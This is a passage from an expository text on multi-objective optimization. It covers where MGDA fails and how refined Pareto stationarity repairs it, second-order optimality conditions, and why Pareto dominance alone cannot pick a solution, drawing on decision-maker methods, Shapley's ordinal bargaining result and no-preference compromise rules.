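$$f_1(x,y)=x^2,\qquad f_2(x,y)=x^2+(y-1)^2.$$

These losses do not conflict, since both are zero at $(0,1)$. Their gradients are $(2x,0)$ and $(2x,2(y-1))$. Every weighted average of the two has first entry $2x$, so the shortest average is the gradient of $f_1$, and MGDA never changes $y$. From $(1,5)$ it moves to $(0,5)$, where the losses are (0, 16), and stops. Lowering $y$ from there would improve $f_2$ without raising $f_1$. In the quartic example, a run reaches $x=0$ only by starting there, but here MGDA converges to a point like $(0,5)$ from every start with $y\neq 1$. Such points are weakly Pareto optimal but not locally Pareto optimal.

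Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero without reaching it, so MGDA slows down instead of stopping. Its update is the step size times the shortest vector in the convex hull of the task gradients, and that vector is never longer than the shortest gradient. If one task's gradient has length 0.001 and the other's has length 10, MGDA moves by at most 0.001 times the step size.

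### Convexity without strict convexity

Both objectives in the last example are convex, but $f_1$ is not strictly convex, because it does not depend on $y$. Stationarity therefore guarantees only weak Pareto optimality there. Hu and Yu study this failure in general. It is common in multi-task networks, where each objective ignores the other tasks' output layers. Their first example has four parameters and three objectives:

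$$f_i(w)=w_0^2+w_i^2,\qquad i=1,2,3.$$

The only Pareto optimal point is the origin, where all three objectives are zero. But a point is Pareto stationary whenever $w_0=0$ and at least one of $w_1,w_2,w_3$ is zero. For example, the point $(0,0,5,7)$ has losses (0, 25, 49) and is stationary with all the weight on $f_1$.

The failure does not require a perfectly fitted task. In another of their examples,

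$$f_1=w_0^2+w_1^2,\qquad f_2=(w_0-1)^2+w_2^2,\qquad f_3=(w_0-2)^2+w_3^2.$$

MGDA started at $(1.5, 1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and ended at $(1.5, 1, 0, 0)$, with losses (3.25, 0.25, 0.25). At the endpoint, the gradients of $f_2$ and $f_3$ with respect to $w_0$ are equal and opposite, so putting half the weight on each makes the point stationary. $f_1$ has zero weight, and MGDA leaves $w_1$ at 1. Setting $w_1=0$ would lower $f_1$ to 2.25 without affecting the other two losses.

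#### Giving each block of parameters its own weights

The obvious repair is to treat each parameter separately. Only $f_1$ depends on $w_1$, so $w_1$ should simply follow the slope of $f_1$. In both of these examples that works, but Hu and Yu give a case in which it makes things worse:

$$f_1=(w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2,\qquad f_2=(w_1-w_2)^2+w_2^2.$$

Both objectives are strictly convex, and the origin is the only stationary point, so ordinary MGDA converges to it. If we instead apply MGDA to each parameter separately, starting at $(1,1)$, neither parameter moves. The slopes of the two objectives are 2 and 0 for $w_1$, and 0 and 2 for $w_2$, so the shortest average is zero in both cases. The same happens at every point where $w_1=w_2$. The calculation for $w_1$ puts all the weight on $f_2$ and the calculation for $w_2$ puts it all on $f_1$, but no single set of weights makes the weighted average of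 the full gradients zero.

So some parameters can safely have their own weights and others cannot. *Refined Pareto stationarity* divides the parameters into blocks and requires a separate set of weights for each block. Within a block, the weighted average of the gradients must be zero, and only objectives that depend on the block may have positive weight. The following algorithm finds the blocks:

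1. Draw a node for each objective and each parameter, and connect an objective to every parameter that it depends on.
2. Look for a cycle, meaning a route along the connections that returns to its starting node without repeating any connection.
3. Merge the parameters on the cycle into one block, and connect the block to every objective that depends on any of them.
4. Repeat until no cycles remain.

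With $m$ objectives and $d$ parameters, the computation takes on the order of $d(m+d)$ operations. The first example has no cycle, so all four parameters stay separate. The counterexample has a cycle from $f_1$ to $w_1$ to $f_2$ to $w_2$ and back to $f_1$, so the two parameters form one block and the method becomes ordinary MGDA.

Cycles matter because two blocks that share two objectives can have different relative weights for them. If two blocks share at most one objective, we can rescale one block's weights to match the other's on any shared objective. Without cycles, we can repeat this from block to block without undoing an earlier adjustment, which gives one set of weights for all the parameters. The proof handles zero weights separately.

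This argument proves the first theorem in the paper, that every refined stationary point is also Pareto stationary. A companion lemma states that every Pareto optimal point is refined stationary. The refined condition therefore excludes some Pareto stationary points that are not Pareto optimal, without excluding any that are.

The second theorem is that every refined stationary point is Pareto optimal when each objective is strictly convex in the blocks it depends on. Suppose some $z$ dominates a refined stationary point $w$. A weighted sum of the objectives is minimal at $w$ and strictly convex in the blocks it involves, so $z$ must agree with $w$ on those blocks. Removing those blocks and repeating the argument for the rest eventually gives $z=w$, which is a contradiction.

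The third theorem does not need convexity. It concerns RP-MGDA, which applies MGDA to all the blocks in parallel. If the objectives are bounded below and have Lipschitz gradients, and the steps are small enough, the smallest search direction found in $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for ordinary MGDA.

#### What the experiments found

Hu and Yu ran MGDA and RP-MGDA from 512 starting points on a problem with three parameters and two quadratic objectives. MGDA ended at a suboptimal stationary point in 372 runs (73%), while RP-MGDA always reached a Pareto optimal point. Adding a positive multiple of $\|w\|^2$ to each objective makes them strictly convex, but a large multiple moved the solutions away from the original front, and a small one left MGDA near the same bad solutions.

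The California housing experiment used a linear model with eight weights and four objectives, each based on a different subset of the features. Running RP-MGDA from MGDA's final solution improved that solution in 18 of 20 trials. This problem satisfies the conditions of the second theorem, so the refined solutions are Pareto optimal.

The evidence from neural networks is more limited. In one experiment, four clients each trained a small network that fed into a shared one. RP-MGDA reached lower losses than MGDA for three clients and a similar loss for the fourth. In another experiment, with three levels of image classification, only the third objective improved. These networks were small, and because their losses are not convex, lower losses do not show that the solutions are Pareto optimal.

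The method also needs each objective to depend on only a few of the parameters. In random problems with 100 objectives and 100 parameters, the algorithm kept every parameter separate when 1.5% of the possible connections were present. At 7%, it merged them all into one block, which made the refined condition the same as the ordinary one.

In the two-digit network, refinement would train each output layer on its own loss, as the usual multi-task implementation of MGDA already does. But the shared encoder, which holds nearly all the parameters, would form a single block, so it would still stop learning if one task's gradient on it were zero. Refinement doesn't help with the quartic example either, because that example has only one parameter.

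### Second-order conditions

Second derivatives can detect that $x=0$ is not locally Pareto optimal. For several parameters, the *Hessian* $\nabla^2 f_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of objective $i$, and $d^\top\nabla^2 f_i\,d$ is its curvature in the direction $d$. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Second-Order Optimality Conditions for Multiobjective Optimization Problems with Constraints*, prove a necessary condition that takes a simple form when there are no constraints and the second derivatives are continuous. Suppose $\theta$ is weakly Pareto optimal, and let $d$ be any direction in which no objective rises to first order, so that $\nabla f_i(\theta)\cdot d\le 0$ for every $i$. Then there are weights $\lambda_i\ge 0$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

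$$\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla f_i(\theta)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i\, d^\top\nabla^2 f_i(\theta)\,d\ \ge 0.$$

The weights may depend on the direction. The theorem applies on any open set of parameters, including a small neighbourhood of $\theta$, so the condition is also necessary for local weak Pareto optimality.

In the quartic example, a step to the right from $x=0$ raises no objective to first order. The only possible weights are 1 and 0, and the second derivative of $f_1$ is −24, so the condition fails. At $x=-1$ the weights are the same, but the second derivative of $f_1$ is 36, so the condition holds. Strictly between −1 and 0, a step in either direction raises one of the objectives to first order, so there is no direction in which to check the condition.

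Two parameters are needed to see why the condition uses the curvature of the weighted sum. Take

$$f_1=x+ay^2,\qquad f_2=-x+by^2.$$

At the origin the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the weights must be equal. Only directions along the $y$-axis raise neither objective to first order. The condition then requires $a+b\ge 0$.

- If $a+b>0$, the sum $f_1+f_2=(a+b)y^2$ is never negative. Both objectives are zero at the origin, so nothing can be lower on both, and it is easy to check that nothing dominates the origin.
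- If $a+b<0$, moving along the curve $x=\tfrac{b-a}{2}y^2$ changes both objectives by $\tfrac{a+b}{2}y^2$, so both fall.

With $a=1$ and $b=-3$, a step along the $y$-axis raises $f_1$. Moving along the curve $x=-2y^2$ instead lowers both objectives by $y^2$, because the small change in $x$ gives up some of the decrease in $f_2$ to lower $f_1$. Neither gradient is zero at the origin, so a Pareto stationary point can fail to be locally Pareto optimal even when no single objective is stationary there.

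#### Conditions that guarantee local optimality

Smale found a sufficient condition for a Pareto stationary point to be locally Pareto optimal. Lovison (2010) restates it for maximization in *Singular Continuation*; the signs here are for minimization. The problem must have at least as many parameters as objectives, the gradients of the $m$ objectives must span exactly $m-1$ dimensions, and all the stationarity weights must be positive. The weighted sum of the objectives must also curve upward in every direction perpendicular to all the gradients. The example with $a+b>0$ meets all these requirements.

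Smale's theory also defines stability in a way that matches the results of the descent runs. A stationary point is *stable* if every path that starts close enough to it and continually improves all objectives stays near it. In the quartic example, $x=0$ is unstable because such a path can start just to the right of zero and run all the way to $x=2$. The points of $[-1,0)$ are stable.

*Tracing locally Pareto optimal points by numerical integration* (Bolten, Doganay and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler condition for two objectives. If the weighted sum has zero gradient and curves upward in every direction, the point is locally Pareto optimal. Unlike Smale's condition, this one also covers points with a zero weight, such as $x=-1$ and $x=2$ in the quartic example. But some locally Pareto optimal points don't satisfy it. No nearby point dominates $x=-0.5$, for example, but the weighted sum has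 a local maximum there, with a second derivative of about −0.41.

Researchers have extended these conditions to constrained problems. *Optimality Conditions in Vector Optimization* (2013) gives necessary conditions under inequality constraints, and *Second-order optimality conditions for $C^{1,1}$ sparsity constrained optimization problems via disjunctive programming* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for problems that limit the number of non-zero parameters.

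#### What curvature cannot rule out

The necessary condition can hold at bad points when the relevant curvature is zero. If $f_1$ were $-x^4$ and $f_2$ were still $(x-3)^2$, the point $x=0$ would satisfy the condition even though a small step to the right would improve both objectives. The point $(0,5)$ from the example with a perfectly fitted task must also satisfy it because that point is weakly Pareto optimal.

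No condition on derivatives at a single point can rule out $[-1,0)$ either, because those points are locally Pareto optimal. Lovison notes that derivatives cannot distinguish local Pareto optima from global ones, and that telling them apart requires comparing solutions after finding them.

### Whether training methods check curvature

Convergence guarantees for multi-objective training usually establish only the first-order condition, Pareto stationarity. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, state that the algorithms can guarantee only Pareto stationary points for non-convex networks. *MultiBalance* (2024), a method for large recommendation systems, accepts a solution as approximately stationary when its search direction is short enough. Krklec Jerinkić, Rutešić and Trombini (2025), in *ASMOP*, assume that the objectives are twice differentiable,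 but their convergence result for non-convex problems still concerns stationary points. The end points in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) are also stationary points.

Some single-objective methods check the curvature where the gradient is small. *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) looks for a point where the gradient is small and the most negative curvature is close to zero. When the gradient is small but the curvature is too negative, the algorithm starts a separate procedure to leave the saddle point.

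The size of the Hessian is one obstacle to doing this for several objectives. Even for the small two-digit network, it has about 500 million entries per objective. Algorithms can estimate extreme curvatures without storing the whole matrix, but a multi-objective check would also have to restrict the search to directions in which no objective rises to first order.

With fixed weights, an explicit check may be unnecessary. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves that, under smoothness and step-size assumptions, gradient descent on a single function avoids stationary points with negative curvature, including local maxima, from almost every starting point. The theorem can apply to a weighted sum with fixed weights because that sum is a single function. It does not directly cover gradient balancing methods, whose weights change at every step.

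Comparing several solutions is a more practical safeguard against dominated local optima. In *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees*, Lapucci, Mansueto and Pucci (2024) set a realistic target for non-convex problems of finding a collection of stationary points, none of which dominates another. Their method improves each solution in the collection along common descent directions. It then explores directions that lower only some objectives, keeps any new point that no member of the collection dominates, and discards members that the new point dominates.

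On the quartic example, suppose the method starts with only $x=-1$ and its trial step sizes begin at 1 and halve after each rejection. There is no common descent direction there, but moving right lowers $f_2$. The first accepted step lands on $x=3$, with losses (27, 0). In the next round, a shorter step from $x=-1$ lands on $x=1$, with losses (−13, 4). These dominate the losses (−5, 16) at $x=-1$, so the method discards $x=-1$.

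## Why dominance alone cannot single out a solution

On the quartic example, the method of Lapucci and colleagues can keep adding points from $[2,3]$, but it never discards any of them because none dominates another. It keeps both $x=2$, with losses (−32, 1), and $x=3$, with losses (27, 0), so someone who needs one model still has to choose.

In multiple criteria decision making, the choice is usually left to the user, called the *decision maker*. Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, describes solving a multiobjective problem as helping the decision maker find the Pareto optimal solution that pleases them most. Emmerich and Deutz also treat the final decision as a separate step, in which the decision maker weighs the trade-offs and tightens the limits on the objectives after the front is known.

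### Dominance is a partial order

Dominance is a *partial order*, which means it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. By definition, it leaves every pair of different points on the front unranked. Miettinen therefore calls Pareto optimal solutions "mathematically equally good", and Misitano (2024), in *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability*, notes that nobody can order them from worst to best without a decision maker's input.

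Calling two solutions "equally good" when neither dominates the other can mislead, because they are unranked rather than tied. In the table of five networks, A has losses (1, 4), B has (2, 2) and D has (3, 3). A neither dominates nor is dominated by B or D. If A were tied with both, B and D would also be equally good, but B dominates D because both its losses are lower. Dominance therefore doesn't justify choosing among Pareto optimal solutions at random or treating them as interchangeable.

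No preference is needed when one solution minimizes every loss at once, as $(0,1)$ does for the losses $x^2$ and $x^2+(y-1)^2$. Large networks may sometimes come close to minimizing all their training losses at once.

### Every Pareto optimal outcome is best for someone

Let $y^*$ be the losses of a Pareto optimal solution. Give every attainable outcome $y$ the score

$$s(y)=\max_i\,(y_i-y_i^*),$$

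which is the largest amount by which $y$ exceeds $y^*$ on any objective. Then $y^*$ has a lower score than every other attainable outcome.

The score of $y^*$ is 0. Suppose some other attainable $y$ has a score of 0 or less. Then $y_i\le y_i^*$ for every $i$, and at least one inequality is strict because $y\ne y^*$. So $y$ dominates $y^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $y^*$ is Pareto optimal.

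If we use B's losses as $y^*$, the scores of networks A, B, C, D and E are 2, 0, 2, 1 and 3. If we use A's losses instead, the scores are 0, 1, 3, 2 and 1. Each set of scores reflects the preferences of a possible user who has particular targets and wants to keep the worst miss as small as possible. Dominance gives us no reason to favour one of these users over the other, so it can't justify rejecting B in favour of A.

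Ranking outcomes by $s$ does not always reward an improvement. With B's losses as the targets, the outcomes (1, 4) and (0, 4) both score 2, although the second dominates the first. A different ranking avoids this by placing every outcome that meets all the targets above every outcome that misses one, and ordering each group by total loss, lowest first. This ranking always puts a dominating outcome above the one it dominates. Its best attainable outcome is still $y^*$, because no other attainable outcome meets all the targets.

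Choosing one solution takes a preference, but this does not settle whose preference to use. It could come from a developer, a regulator, or a general rule for picking a compromise. Letting the user choose requires the further premise that the user is best placed to judge the trade-offs. Miettinen assumes this, taking the decision maker to be a single person who knows the application well, though not necessarily the mathematics.

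### With two objectives, order alone picks an extreme

Suppose a rule tries to find a fair middle point without asking for anyone's preferences, using only the order of the losses, meaning which of two outcomes is better on each objective. It must then choose the same solution when someone replaces a loss with a strictly increasing function of it. Practitioners routinely make such replacements. For example, root-mean-square error is the square root of mean squared error, and perplexity, a common measure for language models, is the exponential of the average log loss. Neither change affects which of two models does better on the task.

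Take two losses $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 2, and let the attainable outcomes be all pairs with $a+b\ge 2$. The front is the segment $a+b=2$. Now measure the same losses on new scales:

$$a'=\frac{a^2}{2},\qquad b'=2-\frac{(2-b)^2}{2}.$$

Both functions are strictly increasing and map the range from 0 to 2 onto itself. Since $a$ and $2-b$ are never negative,

$$a+b\ge 2\iff a\ge 2-b\iff \frac{a^2}{2}\ge\frac{(2-b)^2}{2}\iff a'+b'\ge 2.$$

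So the attainable set is the same on the new scales as on the old ones, and a rule that uses only order must return the same pair of numbers both times. But it must also select the same solution, and the solution with losses $(1,1)$ on the old scales has losses $(0.5,1.5)$ on the new ones. If the rule returns $(1,1)$ both times, it selects a different solution the second time, one whose old losses were about $(1.41,0.59)$.

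The rule can therefore return only a pair that the change of scale leaves alone. For $a$, this requires $a^2/2=a$, so $a$ is 0 or 2, and the same holds for $b$. That leaves four pairs:

- $(0,0)$ is the ideal point, which is not attainable.
- $(2,2)$ is attainable, but every other attainable outcome dominates it.
- $(0,2)$ is the outcome for someone who gives the first objective absolute priority.
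- $(2,0)$ is the outcome for someone who gives the second objective absolute priority.

Applying the same change of scale again moves the middle solution from $(0.5,1.5)$ to $(0.125,1.875)$, and applying it once more moves it to about $(0.008,1.992)$. Order alone does not distinguish the middle of this front from a point almost at its end.

#### What the argument assumes

The result depends on which changes of scale we allow. If only the unit and zero point of each loss may change, the argument fails, because the only such change that maps the range from 0 to 2 onto itself leaves every value the same. A rule may then pick the middle, but it has to treat differences in loss as meaningful. This is a natural position, since a loss function produces numbers. However, the numbers do not determine whether squared or unsquared error better reflects what the user cares about, and that decision can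 change which model the rule selects.

The attainable set must also be continuous. Among the three Pareto optimal networks A, B and C, network B ranks second on both tasks, so a rule based on ranks can choose it without using the sizes of the losses. But if two more training runs give losses (2.5, 1.8) and (3, 1.5), the front has five outcomes and the same rule chooses the new middle one, (2.5, 1.8). The choice depends on where the search happened to find solutions, not on anyone's preferences.

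#### Shapley's result on bargaining

The same argument appears in bargaining theory, where two players negotiate over a set of possible utilities. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed utility called the *disagreement point*. A solution is *ordinal* if it depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that every Pareto efficient ordinal solution for two players gives one player everything available and the other nothing beyond the disagreement point.

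Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, sketch Shapley's proof. It also uses a change of scale that maps the problem to itself, and it leaves the same four points. If we count lower losses as higher utility, $(2,2)$ is the disagreement point, and $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ are the discriminatory solutions. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, states the result as the claim that only dictatorial rules are ordinal for two agents.

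The best-known bargaining rules avoid this result by using more than each player's ranking of the outcomes. John Nash's 1950 solution, for example, treats two utility functions as equivalent only if they differ in nothing but unit and zero point. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) notes that the outcome of such rules depends on the curvature of the utility functions, which expresses the players' attitudes to risk and is not preserved by an ordinal change of scale.

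### The exception for three or more objectives

Shapley later found an ordinal solution for three players that is Pareto efficient and treats them alike. To see how it works, suppose three tasks can improve over a baseline model by amounts that add up to at most 1. The baseline is $d=(0,0,0)$, and the front consists of improvements that add up to exactly 1.

1. Find the point $x$ for which replacing any one coordinate with the baseline's gives a point on the front. Here that means $x_2+x_3=1$, $x_1+x_3=1$ and $x_1+x_2=1$, so $x=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This point lies beyond the front.
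2. Treat $x$ as the new baseline and repeat. The next points are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac38)$.
3. Continue. The points alternate between the two sides of the front and converge to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.

Each step depends only on whether certain points lie on the front, which a strictly increasing change of scale does not affect. With two tasks, the same procedure makes no progress, because it moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and then back to $(0,0)$.

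The exception is valid, so the invariance argument does not rule out a symmetric compromise among three or more objectives. But the compromise depends on the baseline, so the choice is still not settled. If we start from $(0.3,0,0)$ in the same example, the procedure converges to about $(0.53,0.23,0.23)$. Bargainers have a natural disagreement point, whereas a developer could use an untrained network, last year's model or the nadir point as the baseline.

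Even with the baseline fixed, there are many such rules. *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* (Samet and Safra, 2005) constructs a continuum of ordinal, symmetric and efficient solutions for three or more players. *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) shows that Shapley's three-player rule is unique only under an additional axiom. This axiom requires the choice to stay the same when some outcomes become unavailable, as long as the chosen outcome, the disagreement point and the points on the front that the procedure uses remain available. The ordering of the losses does not supply this axiom, so adopting it is a further judgment.

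### Information that settles the choice

For the parabolas $f_1=x^2$ and $f_2=(x-2)^2$, the Pareto set is $[0,2]$. The table applies five kinds of preference to it.

| Preference | What someone must supply | Example | Chosen $x$ | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | a ranking of all possible outcomes | make $f_1+\sqrt{f_2}$ as small as possible | 0.5 | (0.25, 2.25) |
| Weights | an exchange rate between the losses | a unit of $f_2$ counts three times as much as a unit of $f_1$ | 1.5 | (2.25, 0.25) |
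| Targets | a desired value for each loss and a way to measure misses | aim for (1, 0) and minimize the larger miss | 1.25 | (1.56, 0.56) |
| Limits | a maximum for every loss except one | keep $f_1$ at or below 0.64 and minimize $f_2$ | 0.8 | (0.64, 1.44) |
| Priorities | an order of importance | minimize $f_1$ and use $f_2$ only to break ties | 0 | (0, 4) |

A utility function requires the most from the user, because it must rank outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, say that people seldom know their own utility function explicitly, though the concept has been important in developing methods. If a lower loss always raises the user's utility when the other losses stay the same, the outcome with the highest utility is Pareto optimal.

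Priorities require the least input, but they are extreme. In the last row, no improvement in $f_2$ justifies any increase in $f_1$, even though moving from $x=0$ to $x=0.01$ would lower $f_2$ by about 0.04 and raise $f_1$ by only 0.0001.

Weights and targets depend on the scales of the losses. If $f_1$ is replaced with $\sqrt{f_1}$, the same weights or the same measure of distance from the targets will usually select another solution. Limits and priorities will still select the same solution, provided the limit is converted to the new scale, so that $f_1\le 0.64$ becomes $\sqrt{f_1}\le 0.8$. This is consistent with the invariance argument because the number 0.64 comes from the user, not from the order of the losses.

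Targets do not always lead to a single solution. In *satisficing*, the decision maker accepts any solution that reaches every target. With targets of (2.25, 2.25), every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5 qualifies, so the decision maker needs another criterion to choose among them.

#### Partial information

Users can also state partial preferences, which narrow the Pareto set without selecting a single point. Miettinen and colleagues list methods in which the user compares solutions or indicates which losses should decrease, which should stay the same and which may increase. In other methods, the user states a *marginal rate of substitution*, the improvement in one objective that exactly compensates for a small worsening in another.

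Suppose someone prefers $x=1$ to $x=1.5$ and judges outcomes by a weighted sum whose weights are unknown. With weight $\lambda$ on $f_1$, the first solution scores 1 and the second scores $0.25+2\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed $3/8$. The best solution for weight $\lambda$ is $x=2-2\lambda$, so this one comparison rules out every solution with $x \ge 1.25$.

*Reduction of the Pareto Set in Multicriteria Economic Problem with CES Functions* (Zakharov, 2018) describes Vladimir Noghin's method for shrinking the Pareto set using one trade the user would accept. If a user would let $f_2$ rise by 1 to lower $f_1$ by 1, the method keeps $f_1$ as an objective and replaces $f_2$ with $f_1+f_2$. The minima of these two functions are at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the Pareto set shrinks from $[0,2]$ to $[0,1]$. To the right of 1, a small step to the left lowers $f_1$ by more than it raises $f_2$, so the user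 would accept it. The method assumes that the user would trade at this rate for any amount and at every level of the losses, which is a strong assumption for someone who cares more about a loss when it is high.

Even excluding extreme trade-offs takes a preference. Miettinen gives Arthur Geoffrion's 1968 definition of *proper* Pareto optimality, which excludes solutions where accepting a loss in one objective could bring an unboundedly larger gain in another. For the parabolas, this removes $x=0$. Moving from there to a small positive $x$ lowers $f_2$ by $4/x-1$ for each unit by which $f_1$ rises, and this ratio has no upper limit. But if we measure each loss by the distance instead of its square, the ratio is always 1 and $x=0$ is proper. The requirement therefore depends on more than how each objective ranks the solutions, and anyone who sets a specific upper limit on the ratio has stated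 a preference.

All these methods depend on usable answers from the decision maker. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for interactive optimization, observes that existing interactive methods assume the decision maker can give stable information in the form each method requires.

### Does dominance already presuppose preferences?

So far, preferences were needed only to choose among Pareto optimal solutions. A more radical objection is that discarding dominated solutions also requires a preference. Network B is better than network D only if someone wants both losses to be low.

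#### The Edgeworth–Pareto principle

The *Edgeworth–Pareto principle* is the claim that the best solutions always lie in the Pareto set. Baskov and Noghin (2021), in *The Edgeworth–Pareto Principle in the Case of a Type-2 Fuzzy Preference Relation*, write that researchers relied on it without proper justification until the start of this century. Noghin then derived it from explicit axioms about the decision maker. Stated for losses, the two that turned out to be needed are:

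- *The Pareto axiom.* The decision maker prefers any outcome to one that it dominates.
- *The exclusion axiom.* If the decision maker prefers $y$ to $x$ when comparing the two, then $x$ is not among the choices from any set that also contains $y$.

The principle follows by contradiction. Suppose someone chooses $x$ when some attainable $y$ dominates it. By the Pareto axiom, they prefer $y$ to $x$, so by the exclusion axiom, they cannot choose $x$ from a set that contains $y$.

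Noghin's original axioms also required preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ must prefer $x$ to $z$. The proof does not use transitivity, so the principle covers even people whose preferences form a cycle. But *An axiomatization of the generalized Edgeworth-Pareto principle in terms of choice functions* (2006) shows that the principle can fail if either of the two remaining axioms is dropped.

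The exclusion axiom fails, for example, when a team deploys network B and keeps D as a backup because the two make different mistakes. The Pareto axiom fails when the user wants a quantity, such as the length of a chatbot's answers, to be neither too high nor too low.

An apparent failure may also mean that an objective is missing. If D needs half as much memory as B, someone may reasonably prefer D, and adding memory as a third objective makes D undominated by B. Miettinen explains choices outside the Pareto set in this way and holds that a rational decision maker always chooses a Pareto optimal solution "if the problem is correctly specified". Checking that condition requires knowing what the decision maker wants.

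#### Six problems in which filtering can fail

Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, test what happens when someone filters by dominance first and asks about preferences afterwards. Their six problems have two measured quantities, $f_1$ and $f_2$, such as completion time and cost. One or two people score each quantity, and the best solution has the highest weighted sum of scores:

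$$Z(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{i}\sum_{k} w_{k,i}\,z_{k,i}(f_i),$$

where $z_{k,i}$ is person $k$'s score for quantity $i$ and $w_{k,i}$ is its weight. Some scores peak at a target value inside the possible range, so neither minimizing nor maximizing the quantity is right. The paper therefore computes the front for all four combinations of minimizing and maximizing, and checks whether the best solution is on any of them.

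| Problem | Attainable set | Scores for $f_1$ | Scores for $f_2$ | Best solution | On a front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rectangle | falling | rising | corner | yes |
| 2 | rectangle | falling | peaked | on an edge, between corners | no |
| 3 | disc | falling | peaked | boundary | yes |
| 4 | disc | peaked | peaked | interior | no |
| 5 | disc | two people, opposed, linear | two people, same peak | boundary | yes |
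| 6 | disc | two people, opposed, curved | two people, same peak | interior | no |

In the rectangle, the two quantities vary independently, so each of the four fronts is a single corner. The best solution to problem 2 has the lowest $f_1$ and the target value of $f_2$, and it is not at a corner. In the disc, the four fronts together cover the whole boundary but none of the interior, so filtering by dominance discards the solution to problem 4 that matches both targets exactly.

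Problem 6 is less obvious because one person always wants more of $f_1$ and the other always wants less, yet the sum of their curved scores peaks in between. Problem 5 differs only in that the scores are straight lines, so their weighted sum is also a straight line. That sum rises with $f_1$ because the person who wants more of it has more weight, so the best solution is at the boundary.

These examples show that filtering on measured quantities can discard the preferred solution, but, as Özer and Wolfert point out, they do not show how often this happens. Their own method also succeeds by construction, because it maximizes $Z$ over the entire attainable set and $Z$ defines the best solution.

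#### Using satisfaction as the objective

A defender of dominance can reply that these problems use the wrong objectives. If a user wants $f_2$ to be close to a target, the objective should be the user's satisfaction with $f_2$, not $f_2$ itself. Every score $z_{k,i}$ would then be an objective to maximize, and dominance would apply to the scores.

If all the weights are positive, a solution with the highest attainable $Z$ is Pareto optimal. Any attainable solution that was at least as good on every score and better on one would have an even higher $Z$, which is impossible. The same proof works for any way of combining the scores that rises whenever one score rises while the others stay the same.

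The reply is even stronger for problems 2 and 4, because each has a solution with the highest attainable score on both quantities. That solution dominates every other, so no weights are needed to find it.

In Problem 6, by contrast, every attainable solution with $f_2$ at its target is Pareto optimal in the scores, because changing $f_2$ would make both people less satisfied and changing $f_1$ would make one of them less satisfied. The best solution is on this front, but so are many others, including some that strongly favour one person. Only the weights in $Z$ single it out, and using them requires the two people's scores to be on a common scale. Replacing one person's score with an increasing function of it would generally move the peak.

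By the reply's argument, the Edgeworth–Pareto principle still holds, but Özer and Wolfert are right in practice that someone has to know the score functions before discarding any solution. This requirement matters little for an ordinary training loss, which people usually want to be as low as possible, and more for a quantity whose ideal value lies between its extremes.

Both sides agree that dominance alone cannot determine the final choice. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) criticizes Pareto analysis partly because it leaves the selection "underdetermined" without explicit preferences. Miettinen involves a decision maker for the same reason.

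## Rules that pick a compromise without asking the user

*No-preference methods* use a general rule to choose one solution when there is no decision maker. Supporters argue that some points on the front are special, either because of the front's shape or because only one point meets a short list of reasonable requirements.

For the two parabolas, the best-known rules all choose $x=1$, because the front is symmetric and each rule treats the objectives alike. A lopsided front separates them. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1, with

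$$f_1=t,\qquad f_2=(1-t)^2.$$

Raising $t$ raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$, so every $t$ is Pareto optimal. The ideal point is $(0,0)$ and the nadir point is $(1,1)$.

### Distance to the ideal point and the worst loss

Everyone would take the ideal point if it were attainable, so a natural rule is to get as close to it as possible. Writing $z$ for the ideal point, we minimize

$$D_p=\Big(\sum_i (f_i-z_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

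for some exponent $p\ge 1$. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, credits this family of rules to Yu. With $p=2$, $D_p$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and setting its derivative to zero gives $t=2(1-t)^3$, or $t\approx 0.410$.

With $p=1$, the rule minimizes the equal-weight sum $t+(1-t)^2$ and chooses $t=0.5$. As $p$ grows, the largest term gets more weight, and in the limit the rule minimizes the *worst loss*, $\max_i(f_i-z_i)$. In this example, the minimum is where $t=(1-t)^2$, so $t\approx 0.382$ and both losses are about 0.382. The worst-loss rule is meant to keep any task from falling far behind the others. Because it considers only the largest term, it can tie an outcome with one that dominates it, so it needs a tie-breaker.

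Choosing the exponent $p$ requires a judgment about how much uneven losses matter, because the Pareto front doesn't determine which choice is right. With $p=1$, a small reduction counts the same for every loss. With $p=2$, it counts twice as much for a loss of 0.4 as for a loss of 0.2. Under the worst-loss rule, only a reduction in the largest loss counts.

### Knee points

A *knee* is a point on the front where a small improvement in any objective causes a large deterioration in another. The motive for choosing a knee, according to the 2021 tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, is that this trade-off gives someone there little reason to leave.

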